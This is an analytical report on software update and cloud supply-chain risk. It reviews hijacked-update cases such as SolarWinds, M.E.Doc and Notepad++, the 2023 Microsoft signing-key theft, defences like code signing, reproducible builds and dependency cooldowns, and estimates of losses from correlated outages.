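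Cloudflare started more than 50 deployments in one week in April 2026 for the system that runs customers' code alone. Its bot file, rebuilt every five minutes, would change about 105,000 times a year. One failure in a year would be a rate of roughly 1 in 100,000 files, though most of those files were nearly identical to the one before and so weren't separate tests. A change to database permissions caused the failure, and if engineers make 200 changes of that kind a year, the rate is 1 in 200.

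An acceptable failure rate depends on how much downtime customers will tolerate. Suppose they accept 53 minutes a year (99.99% availability) and the company makes 100,000 comparable changes a year. The December outage stopped 28% of traffic for 25 minutes, equivalent to seven minutes of total outage, so the company could have seven such failures a year, or about 1 in 14,000 changes. The November outage stopped most traffic for about three hours, equivalent to at least 90 minutes of total outage, so failures of that size would have to be rarer than about 1 in 170,000 changes to stay within the limit on average.

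A company would need to make about 510,000 changes, or five years' worth, with no such failures to show with 95% confidence that it had achieved the second rate, below 1 in 170,000. A year without a failure after a repair programme is therefore weak evidence that the programme worked. Operators could provide better evidence by publishing how many changes of each kind they make, how they deliver them, and how many they stop early. Changes stopped early are more common than global outages, so a rate based on them would become reliable sooner.

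The benefit of the React rule depends on how many vulnerable websites behind Cloudflare would have been broken into between 2 December and the day their owners installed the fix. Cloudflare could estimate this number by checking which customers' sites were running a flawed version when requests matching the rule arrived. If there were thousands, the protection might justify a 25-minute outage, though customers could have had the protection on 5 December without the outage.

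## Cases of hijacked updates and breached providers

The CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages were accidents, but an attacker who takes over a vendor's update channel can reach just as many machines. Such attackers usually want to stay hidden, so their updates rarely crash anything, and the monitoring that catches faulty updates may miss them.

### How an update can carry an attacker's code

To make an update, programmers write source code, a build system turns it into a finished program, and the vendor publishes the program on a server or in an online store. Customers' computers look for new versions and install them, often with permission to change anything on the machine. An attacker who alters the code at any of these stages doesn't have to break into customers' computers one by one.

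| Case | What the attackers took over | Reach | From first malicious release to discovery | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc, 2017 | The vendor's program and update server | More than 2,000 companies in Ukraine, and others abroad | 74 days, when the attackers struck | Nearly $1 billion in losses at three victims |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | The build system | Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it; fewer than 100 hacked | About nine months | Spying on nine US federal agencies and other victims |
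| Cyberhaven, 2024 | An employee's account at the Chrome Web Store | Browsers that updated during a 25-hour period | 22 hours | Possible theft of login sessions |
| Notepad++, 2025 | A server at the project's hosting company | Selected users | About six months | Break-ins at three or more organizations |
| jscrambler, 2026 | Unclear | Anyone who installed one version | Two days at most | Software that stole passwords and keys |

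About 80% of Ukrainian businesses used the accounting program M.E.Doc. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) identifies a backdoor (hidden code that lets an intruder control a machine) in the M.E.Doc updates of 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. On 27 June the attackers used the backdoor to install NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* traces every initial infection to M.E.Doc's update system and reports that the infection phase lasted a little over three hours.

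NotPetya then spread by itself within companies' networks. A FedEx subsidiary, a drug maker and the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley together lost nearly $1 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*. Heritage Valley lost access to its surgery and radiology computer systems for about a week and to its administrative systems for almost a month.

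Prompt updating sometimes protected M.E.Doc's customers. The attackers also tried to spread ransomware on 18 May, but M.E.Doc had released a clean update the day before. ESET suggests that most customers had already installed it, which removed the backdoor. In June, a customer who installed every update a week late would have been safer, because by luck they would have been running a clean version on 27 June, though NotPetya could still have reached them from another machine on the network.

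The SolarWinds attackers were spies and much more selective. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service got into the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The spies did a test run that October and then put a backdoor into versions of Orion, a network management program, that SolarWinds released between March and June 2020. They changed the program while the build system was assembling it, so a programmer who reread the source code would have found nothing wrong. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) made the attack public on 13 December.

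SolarWinds' *An investigative update of the cyberattack* bases its estimate of fewer than 100 hacked customers on a sample of network records. The company had an interest in reporting a low number, but CISA (2021) and other US agencies also believed that the intruders had gone further with only a small share of the 18,000. Some customers were not hacked because they had downloaded the update but never installed it. The government was still removing intruders from federal networks six months after the attack was discovered, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022).

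Cyberhaven, which sells software that prevents data leaks, detected its attackers much sooner. On 24 December 2024 they used a deceptive email to get an employee's login for Google's Chrome Web Store, then published a malicious version of the company's browser extension. Its chief executive reports in *Cyberhaven's Chrome extension security incident and what we're doing about it* (Ting, 2024) that staff removed this version within an hour of noticing it. But the malicious code stayed active for about two more hours, presumably in browsers that hadn't yet received the replacement. The attackers wanted logins to social media advertising and AI services. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) adds that the same campaign may have reached more than 30 other extensions with over 2.6 million users in total.

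Notepad++ is a free text editor popular with programmers. From June 2025, attackers who had broken into its hosting company's server redirected selected users' update requests to a malicious installer, while most other users got the real one. People who downloaded the program manually from the official website were safe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Notepad++ update server hijacked in targeted attacks*. By early December, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three victims, all with interests in East Asia (Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*). The University of Michigan's *ITS IA Advisory* describes targets in government, telecommunications, finance and other sectors, mainly in Southeast Asia and Central America. The developer published an account of the attack on 2 February 2026 (reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored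 Hackers*, 2026). Users had to install another update to get the fix.

In 2026 many attackers went after open-source packages, which programmers download from public registries and build into their own software. On 11 July someone published a version of jscrambler, a package on the JavaScript registry npm, that stole cloud passwords and cryptocurrency keys as soon as a programmer installed it. It got past npm's recent security improvements, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). Underhill (2026) reports in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* that a few weeks later, a single hijacked account at GitHub, a site where programmers store code, helped spread password-stealing software through hundreds of packages. Amazon blamed a North Korean group for the surge in such attacks. Udinmwen (2026) describes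 in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* how generative AI helps the group disguise its code.

### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

A hosted service installs no updates on customers' machines for attackers to hijack, but its provider holds secrets that protect every customer. When someone signs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a digital pass called a token and signs it with a secret key. In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group used a stolen key to forge tokens and read mail at 22 organizations and in 503 personal accounts.

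This account comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major attacks. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and the attackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They could have opened essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world, so their choice of targets limited the damage more than Microsoft's defences did.

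Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced keys of this type by hand. Microsoft stopped replacing them altogether after that process contributed to a large cloud outage in 2021, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a software flaw let it open business accounts too.

Microsoft's decision resembles a hospital's decision to postpone a patch because the last one caused an outage. The hospital mostly endangers its own systems, but Microsoft endangered all its mail customers, none of whom could replace the key themselves.

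The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June. The next day, an alarm it had built on a detailed access log went off several times, and the department contacted Microsoft. Only customers with a premium licence could see that log, so most organizations couldn't have built the same alarm. Central control had made the theft of the key far more dangerous, but it also made the repair simple. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, eight days after the department reported the problem, which locked the intruders out everywhere at once. They switched to deceptive emails almost immediately.

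Warning the victims was harder because some mistook the notices for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate", and that other large providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of how the group had obtained the key. It soon found the explanation to be inaccurate but corrected it only six months later, after repeated questions from the Board, which had access to Microsoft's staff. By March 2024 Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. Much of the evidence about cloud security consists of providers' own accounts like this one. The US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

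The Board also found that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws they can fix without their customers' help. This supports the suspicion that comparisons between hosted and customer-run Exchange make the hosted version look safer than it is.

### What each defence stops

The usual defences against hijacked updates protect different stages of the process. The table gives their likely effect on three of the attacks.

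| Defence | Notepad++ (redirected downloads) | Cyberhaven (stolen store account) | SolarWinds (altered build) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code signing | Stops it, if the updater checks the signature | Stops it only if the account can't also sign | Misses it |
| Separate, expiring keys | Stops it | Stops it only if a release needs a key the account doesn't control | Misses it |
| Public log of releases | Stops or exposes it | Alerts the company, if someone is watching | Misses it |
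| Reproducible builds | Stops it, if someone compares the files before installation | The same | Stops it |
| Independent approval | Misses it | Stops it, if the second person has a separate login | Misses it, if the reviewer reads only the source code |

With code signing, the vendor computes a hash of the finished program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The customer's computer checks the signature with a matching public key. Notepad++ tightened these checks after the attack, first for the installer and then for the list that tells the updater which file to fetch. But the SolarWinds component carried the company's genuine signature (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020, *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*), because SolarWinds had signed the program after the attackers changed it.

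Signing alone also doesn't stop an attacker from sending customers an old, genuine version with known flaws. The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, addresses this by splitting the work among several keys:

1. The root keys define which other keys are valid. Their holders keep them offline, and several holders have to sign any change.
2. The targets key signs a list of approved files, with their sizes and hashes.
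3. The snapshot key signs a record of which lists are current, so an attacker can't combine old lists with new ones.
4. The timestamp key signs a brief notice that points to the latest snapshot and expires soon, perhaps after a day.

An updater rejects any notice that has expired or has a lower version number than the last one it received. If attackers steal only the timestamp key, which has to stay online, they can hide new updates from customers for a while but can't approve a malicious file.

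Requiring several signatures helps a great deal if the keys are separate. Suppose each of five people has a 5% chance of losing a key to thieves in a given year. If any one key is enough to approve a change, the chance that thieves can approve one is about 23%. If they need three of the five, it falls to about 0.12%. But if all five keys are on the same server, thieves who break into it get them all, so the chance depends on that server's security.

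Key expiry and separation would also have protected Microsoft's customers. A 2016 key with a fixed two-year lifetime would have been useless in 2023, and a properly separated consumer key couldn't have opened the State Department's mail.

A public log records the hash of every release in a list that nobody can secretly edit. The updater rejects any file that isn't in the log, so the attackers who singled out some Notepad++ users would have had to publish their installer's hash there. The log works only if the vendor watches it for releases it didn't make. After its own attack, Cyberhaven set up similar monitoring by having the store's notice of every new version sent to its security team.

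Reproducible builds are the best defense against an attack like the one on SolarWinds. Independent people compile the same source code and check that they get identical files, which requires removing harmless differences such as the time of compilation. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate logins and compares the results, so an attacker would have to alter all three in the same way. Customers can't repeat the check without the source code. The method also fails if the source code is malicious. ESET assumes that the M.E.Doc attackers had the source code, and if they added the backdoor there, every build would have contained it and the builds would still have matched.

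Independent approval prevents one person from publishing a release alone. In October 2026 attackers got around such a rule at LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models, by using stolen access tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them, according to Arghire's *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (2026). A second approval adds little security if the same theft lets attackers both submit and approve a release. The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that in November attackers misused the automated release procedure of Ethersphere, a data-storage project, to publish versions that stole cryptocurrency keys. A signature from that procedure would have confirmed only that the project's own system had made the files.

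### Waiting periods for new packages

Programmers can also protect themselves with a waiting period, or cooldown, during which their tools ignore any new version of a package until it is, for example, seven days old. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) summarizes a post in which the security engineer William Woodruff argued for this. People usually spot a malicious release within hours, so programmers who install new versions automatically on the first day run the greatest risk.

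In eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined, the malicious release was a danger for less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). With a sample of ten, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The sample also excludes undiscovered attacks, which presumably last longer. Waiting a week to update would have avoided the malicious versions of jscrambler and Cyberhaven's extension, but not the SolarWinds backdoor. That backdoor also lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, according to Malpedia's *SUNBURST*, so a week of testing might have revealed nothing suspicious.

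insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, doubts that waiting is a real solution to malicious packages. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that it relies on less careful people getting hacked first and can't last if everyone does it. Beattie and colleagues had admitted the same weakness in their advice on delaying patches. The objection is weaker here, because security companies scan new packages without waiting for a victim. They would still find some attacks if every customer waited, though probably not those that are hard to recognize before the code runs.

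Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* proposes phased rollouts, which vendors use to limit the damage from accidental faults. Sending each release first to a small random group would spread the risk equally and limit the number of early victims. But a rollout has to be stopped when something goes wrong, and crash reports don't reveal stolen passwords, so the registry would still need scanners or a long first stage.

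Waiting is dangerous when the new version fixes a known flaw. The fix for the React flaw of December 2025 reached programmers as new npm packages, and a working exploit existed within 30 hours. A website with a strict seven-day wait would have stayed open to that exploit for more than five days. Most tools therefore let users bypass the wait, and Nesbitt's survey shows that the ways of doing so differ widely.

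| Tool | How a security fix gets through | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot, GitHub's update service | It skips its three-day wait for security updates | Misses fixes that nobody has announced as security fixes |
| Hex (Elixir language) | The wait ends if the installed version has a published flaw or its maintainers have retired it | Depends partly on the maintainers' own declarations |
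| Bundler (Ruby language) | The programmer sets the wait to zero for an installation | Someone has to notice the fix and act |
| Cargo (Rust language), experimental | The programmer asks for one exact version | The same |
| npm, pnpm and Yarn (JavaScript) | The programmer exempts chosen packages | A malicious release of an exempt package also gets through at once |

Dependabot's method suits slow organizations best because nobody has to remember to lift the waiting period. It also makes pnpm and Yarn ignore their own waiting periods for the fix. But Dependabot only proposes the change, so the fix can still sit in a queue unless the organization accepts such proposals automatically. Exemptions are safer when they depend on a notice from outside the project, since an attacker who has stolen the maintainer's login can change what the project declares.

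The length of the delay also matters. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, delays automatic updates of extensions by two hours and exempts publishers it trusts. Cyberhaven took 22 hours to notice the attack on its extension, so a two-hour delay would have made little difference in that case. The security company Snyk waits much longer, 21 days, before proposing routine upgrades, and customers can't change this.

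Nesbitt thinks Linux distributions, which package other people's software into a complete system, don't need another waiting period. Their volunteers review new versions, and Debian normally holds them in a test area for two to ten days. He expects reviewers to notice suspicious code, but in early 2024 they missed a backdoor in xz, a compression tool, added by a contributor who had spent more than two years earning the project's trust. The backdoor reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, and an engineer investigating slow logins found it about five weeks after its release. Debian's slow release process protected users of its stable version, which the backdoor hadn't yet reached.

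### When the vendor or a government uses the channel

None of these defences stops a vendor from deliberately sending something its customers don't want. In June 2024 the US government banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and it banned updates from 29 September. One of its reasons was that Russia could force the company to install malicious software on American computers or to withhold updates. Kaspersky denied being a threat, and the government published no evidence that the company had done either.

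Kaspersky then arranged for another company's product, UltraAV, to take over about a million US customers. In September its software on many Windows computers removed itself and installed UltraAV. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but many hadn't understood that it would happen without their agreement, and some thought they had a virus. Kaspersky's reason, avoiding a gap in protection, was weak because Windows turns on Microsoft's own antivirus program when no other is running, so the company could have asked first at little risk. The replacement was technically an authorized update, so a signature check would not have blocked it.

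Governments have also tried to use update systems for investigations. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write a version of its iPhone software that would let the FBI guess the passcode to a dead attacker's phone. The FBI needed Apple's help because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. The government argued that it wanted access to only one phone, with a court's approval. Apple replied that other authorities would demand the same tool and that the order would undermine trust in its software. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so the courts never settled whether the government could compel such an update.

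Apple's worry about trust matters for patching because some people who suspect that updates may spy on them will turn them off and leave known flaws open. A 2018 Australian law lets agencies require technical help from companies but bars the agencies from demanding a "systemic weakness". This ban protects better against a security hole in everyone's phone than against a special update for one person.

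Governments can also use access to private servers to defend them. In April 2021 the FBI got court permission to remove backdoors from hundreds of hacked Exchange servers without first asking their owners. The FBI didn't install the missing patches, so the owners still had to.

A public log would make secret orders harder to carry out. If phones had refused any software missing from the log, Apple would have had to publish the special version's hash, and researchers could have asked what it was for. But the log wouldn't prevent a government from openly ordering a change for everyone.

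## Estimates of the losses when many customers fail together

A faulty update, a hijacked update or a cloud outage can hit thousands of customers in the same hour. These correlated failures can do more harm than the same number of separate failures, even if no single customer is more likely to fail.

### The arithmetic of a shared supplier

Suppose 1,000 firms run their own systems, and each has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, ten of them fail each year. The standard deviation, which measures how much a typical year differs from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 failures.

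If all 1,000 firms depend on one supplier, which has a 1% chance each year of failing and taking every customer down with it, the average is still ten failures a year, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100. On average, all 1,000 firms fail together in one year per century and none fail in the other 99.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of 100 or more failures in a year | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
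|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent firms | 10 | 3 | Practically none | Practically none |
| Ten suppliers with 100 customers each | 10 | 31 | 9.6% | Practically none |
| Two suppliers with 500 customers each | 10 | 70 | 2% | 0.01% |
| One supplier | 10 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| One supplier that is ten times as reliable | 1 | 32 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If every failure does the same harm, the first four arrangements cause equal harm on average and the last causes far less. But failures can make one another worse. A hospital whose computers crash can normally send patients to a neighbour, which is much harder if the neighbour's computers have crashed too. If total harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the single supplier in the fourth row would cause about 90 times as much harm on average as independent failures. To be as safe as they are, it could fail only about once in 9,000 years. The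 square is an illustration and probably too steep, but if harm grows at all faster than the number of failures, that is a reason not to share a supplier.

### The monoculture debate

Farmers who plant a single crop can lose all of it to one disease. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues applied this idea of a monoculture to Windows, which ran on nearly all personal computers. In *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, Geer says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word for software, in 1997.

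The group distinguished between having spare machines and having different kinds of machines. A spare protects against random faults, because two computers rarely break at the same moment, but not against an attack that works on both. Worms spread quickly among Windows computers because an attack that worked on one worked on nearly all the others. The group therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government. It also wanted Microsoft to publish its interfaces so that customers could switch more easily.

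The paper briefly considers the argument that the security situation was so dire that Microsoft should be put in charge of fixing it. It responds that a less dominant Microsoft would mean more competition and lower prices, but this doesn't settle whether one company can repair a billion machines faster than their owners can. The trade association that published the paper had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently.

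In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replies that diversity costs money. Companies standardize to save on buying and maintaining computers, he says, and a company with several systems would have to write its own programs for each. He adds that airlines don't buy many types of aircraft just to guard against a design defect grounding one of them. This is a good defence of one airline's choice, but a weaker defence of every airline choosing the same aircraft, since a defect would then leave passengers with no other carrier. As with unpatched machines, part of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

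Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the paper, later questioned its argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He argues that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and other software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. But differences between computers offer little protection against a bad update. CrowdStrike's file reached machines behind all kinds of firewalls because their owners had authorized the company to send it.

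Schneier also thinks that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Suppose each of two operating systems has an independent 10% chance of a disastrous flaw in a given year. An organization that uses both has a 19% chance of a disastrous flaw in at least one and a 1% chance of flaws in both. Using both is worse for a ministry that a single break-in would ruin, but better for a hospital that mainly needs to keep half its computers working.

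A 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to give its staff nearly identical desktop computers, reached a similar compromise. Its report, Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, recommends going ahead with the plan, because experts can set up one standard system more carefully than many administrators can set up different ones. Attackers would then turn to flaws in the software itself, so the report also recommends making those flaws harder to exploit by automatically varying details such as where each program keeps its data in memory. An attack written for one computer then usually crashes the next one instead of taking it over. This helps little against a faulty update, because the crash itself is the harm. The participants also had no data on whether bad settings were the main weakness, and suggested that the National Security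 Agency might have some.

Buying from small suppliers can lead to more failures if they are less secure. If each of the ten suppliers in the table failed in 3% of years, they would cause 30 customer failures a year on average, compared with one for the highly reliable single supplier. Different brands may also share components. *Five Lessons from the CrowdStrike Outage*, by the insurance modelling company CyberCube, notes that insurers had treated failures of cloud computers and of computers on customers' premises as separate risks, although both often run Windows.

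### What outsiders could measure in July 2024

Some of the best measurements of the CrowdStrike outage come from American hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to look for ransomware attacks, so they could compare 19 July with the two weeks before. They published the results as *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*.

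The scans showed disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%), involving 1,098 online services. The researchers judged that 239 of these services directly concerned patients, including access to medical scans, fetal monitoring and staff portals for medical records. More than half of the 1,098 were unrelated to care or impossible to identify.

One method tested whether hospitals' record systems answered requests from outside. About six connections a day had failed in the previous two weeks, but 128 failed on 19 July. The median downtime for the 52 organizations in this part of the study was 5.1 hours, which is approximate because the scans were 2.5 hours apart. Of the 553 hospitals identified by the other method, 58% recovered within six hours and 8% took more than 48 hours.

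The large jump makes it very likely that CrowdStrike caused most of these failures, but the team didn't confirm that each hospital used CrowdStrike's software. Scans from outside also miss computers that aren't reachable from the internet, and an address that doesn't respond doesn't prove that doctors had lost their records. The study covers only hospitals that use record software from one company, Epic. The team didn't measure delayed treatment, injuries or deaths.

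Delta Air Lines told the US financial regulator that it expected the CrowdStrike outage to cost it $380 million in revenue and another $170 million in expenses, mostly for stranded customers and crews, according to Fox Business' *Delta estimates CrowdStrike outage cost airline $380M in revenue*. It saved $50 million in fuel because it cancelled 7,000 flights over five days. The net loss was about $500 million, or $71,000 per cancelled flight.

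### Modelled losses from the outage

The best-known estimate is that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 companies other than Microsoft. Health care companies lost $1.94 billion, financial companies $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion, according to the breakdown in the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*.

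These figures come from a model, not from the companies' accounts. Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, monitors the service reports of about 6,000 technology businesses. On 19 July, 700 of them reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on a normal workday, and the share calling it critical rose from 18% to 39%, or from 55 businesses to roughly 270. But technology companies were among the least affected, partly because many of them run Linux. The largest estimated losses were in health care, where this monitoring is presumably much less informative.

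Delta's filing provides a rough check on the model, which estimates an average loss of $143 million for the six Fortune 500 airlines. If Delta lost $500 million, the other five lost about $360 million in total, which is plausible, but the average then describes none of the six well. Their combined loss equals about 1.7 days of revenue, using the annual figure of $187.1 billion in Claims Journal (2024).

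Estimates of the worldwide loss vary much more. Digital Watch's *Cyber insurers emerge as winners amid recent CrowdStrike IT outage*, which summarizes a Financial Times article, gives about $15 billion. The modelling company Guidewire Cyence estimated an economic loss of only $1–3 billion, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). That is less than Parametrix's figure for 124 American companies alone, so the two estimates must cover different losses, or at least one must be badly wrong.

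Insurers' losses were smaller because their policies cover only part of what a customer loses. Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, says that most policies start paying for lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours. A company with $10 million in daily sales that can sell nothing for 20 hours loses $8.3 million in revenue. With an eight-hour waiting period, its policy covers 12 of those hours, or $5 million in revenue. If the insurer pays only for lost profit and the profit margin is 10%, the company gets $500,000. The insurer may also argue that some customers bought a day later.

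Guy Carpenter estimated total insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Hampden's *CrowdStrike and the insurance implications* reports a similar range, $270–960 million, from the insurer Coalition. The head of Beazley, another insurer, expected a total in the low single-digit billions, according to Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*. Guy Carpenter built its estimate partly with other companies' models, so the agreement among the lower figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that industry sources called the financial effect negligible, which favours the lower figures. Customers could still have had large losses that insurance didn't cover.

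### Scenarios for a longer cloud outage

The large cloud outages of 2025 lasted between less than an hour and about 15 hours. Insurers also model much longer outages. *Failure of a top cloud service provider could cost US economy* (Lloyd's, 2018) presents a study of 12.4 million US organizations, conducted with the modelling company AIR Worldwide. Its central estimate is that an outage of at least three days at a leading provider would cause $15 billion in losses.

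| Scenario | Length | What the figure covers | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the top three providers fails for all its US customers (2018) | 3–6 days | US businesses | $5.3–19 billion, of which $1.1–3.5 billion insured |
| Extreme interruption of cloud services (2017) | Not comparable | Worldwide effects | $15–121 billion |
| AWS's Dublin region fails (2026) | 24 hours | Revenue of UK companies that use it directly | £1 billion |
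| AWS's Northern Virginia region fails (2026) | 24 hours | The same | £650 million |

The first row comes from Insurance Journal's *$19 Billion in Potential Losses from Cloud Services Failure Mostly Uninsured* (2018), the second from Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*, and the last two from a joint analysis by Parametrix (2026) and the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit. Reinsurance News gives a 95% confidence interval of $11–19 billion around the $15 billion estimate. That interval reflects uncertainty within the model but doesn't cover the bigger question of whether a provider would ever fail for all its customers for three days.

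Specialists who answered a 2025 survey by CyberCube and the reinsurer Munich Re thought an outage of more than 72 hours unlikely but not impossible, according to Business Wire. They also expected a one-day outage of a company's most important provider to cost the company about 1% of its yearly revenue. One day's sales are about 0.27% of a year's, so they must have been counting more than a day of lost sales. If the specialists are right, the British estimates may be several times too low, because those estimates cover only lost revenue. The estimates also exclude losses to the customers and suppliers of the companies that go down.

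In at least one model, data loss costs more than an outage. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) estimates a loss of $14.3 billion from a long outage at a leading cloud provider and $23.8 billion from widespread data loss through a leading operating system. A company can resume work when its provider comes back, but it may never recover destroyed data. When updates are pushed centrally, a hijacked update that destroys data could therefore be much worse than an accidental fault that only causes an outage.

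Losses from several medium-sized failures in a year can also add up. Guy Carpenter counts five such cyber events between May 2023 and July 2024, including CrowdStrike, and estimates that together they could cost insurers more than 10% of a year's premiums. Jain (2026) reports in *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence* that the total length of critical cloud outages fell from 244.8 hours in 2024 to 175.3 hours in 2025. This is little reassurance, since a single long outage could reverse the fall.

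### Concentration and financial supervision

Overall market share can hide how much an important industry depends on one supplier. CrowdStrike had only 15% of its market in 2023 but worked with 298 of the Fortune 500, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The outage disrupted all six Fortune 500 airlines. A 50% limit on any supplier's share of the whole market would not have reduced the airlines' dependence on CrowdStrike. Geer and colleagues' proposal to apply the limit within each critical industry might have, if it had covered security software.

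Parametrix announced that more than 60% of UK companies depend on the cloud for critical functions, but Computer Weekly reports that the share is 11%, and that it rises to 64% only when the researchers weight companies by revenue. Most British companies could therefore keep their critical functions running through a cloud outage, but most of the economy's revenue comes from companies that might not. Among organizations that use the cloud, 80% depend on Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

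Financial regulators have begun to supervise these suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts, check whether they rely too heavily on one supplier and plan how they would leave a supplier. EU authorities can inspect suppliers they designate as critical and make recommendations to them. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but not CrowdStrike. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party", and the financial regulators can then require it to test its services and report serious incidents.

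Neither regime limits market share, so a supplier can meet every requirement and still take down most of its customers with one bad release. Both regimes exist to protect finance, but Parametrix estimates that health care and airlines suffered just over half of the Fortune 500's losses in July 2024. Those sectors could still benefit if financial supervisors made suppliers release configuration changes in stages, since suppliers often use the same release system for all customers. Supervisors could also collect the counts of successful and failed changes, which suppliers rarely publish.

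In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of the financial firms surveyed named cyber attacks among the five biggest risks to the financial system, according to the UK government's *The value of resilience*. The survey measures concern rather than losses, and doesn't separate attacks on a shared supplier from attacks on one bank.

### Outage losses and prevented break-ins

Whether central push is worth its risks depends on how these losses compare with those from the break-ins it prevents. CyberCube raises the question and suspects that waiting to test updates could turn out far worse in a widespread attack, but gives no figures. On average, central push comes out ahead when

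b × s × L > f × D

Here b is the yearly number of break-ins through flaws that already have a patch, s is the share of them that central push would prevent, and L is the average loss per break-in. The expected number of mass failures a year caused by central push is f, and the loss from each is D.

Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion for the Fortune 500 can serve as D. L could be $10 million, which *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* gives as the average cost of an attack that forces a hospital to work without its normal systems. It could also be $300 million, close to the average for the three NotPetya victims that lost nearly $1 billion between them.

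| How often central push causes a $5.4 billion outage | Average cost a year | Break-ins it must prevent each year at $10 million each | At $300 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | $2.7 billion | 270 | 9 |
| Every 6 years | $900 million | 90 | 3 |
| Every 20 years | $270 million | 27 | About 1 |

CyberCube estimated that insured losses as large as CrowdStrike's occur every two to six years. The estimate covers all kinds of cyber disasters, so faulty updates alone should cause such losses less often. The 20-year figure is invented. Preventing 270 break-ins a year among 499 companies is implausible, but preventing 27 would mean about one for every 18 companies. If the break-ins caused losses on NotPetya's scale, preventing a handful would be enough. The result therefore depends heavily on rare, enormous attacks, which are the hardest to count. NotPetya is also an awkward example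 of the benefits of updating, because it got in through a hijacked update.

Staged rollout changes the comparison more than any of these assumptions. If CrowdStrike had stopped its file after it reached 1% of machines and losses had fallen in proportion, the outage would have cost the Fortune 500 about $54 million. Even with one such failure every two years, central push would need to prevent only about three $10 million break-ins a year to offset the losses.

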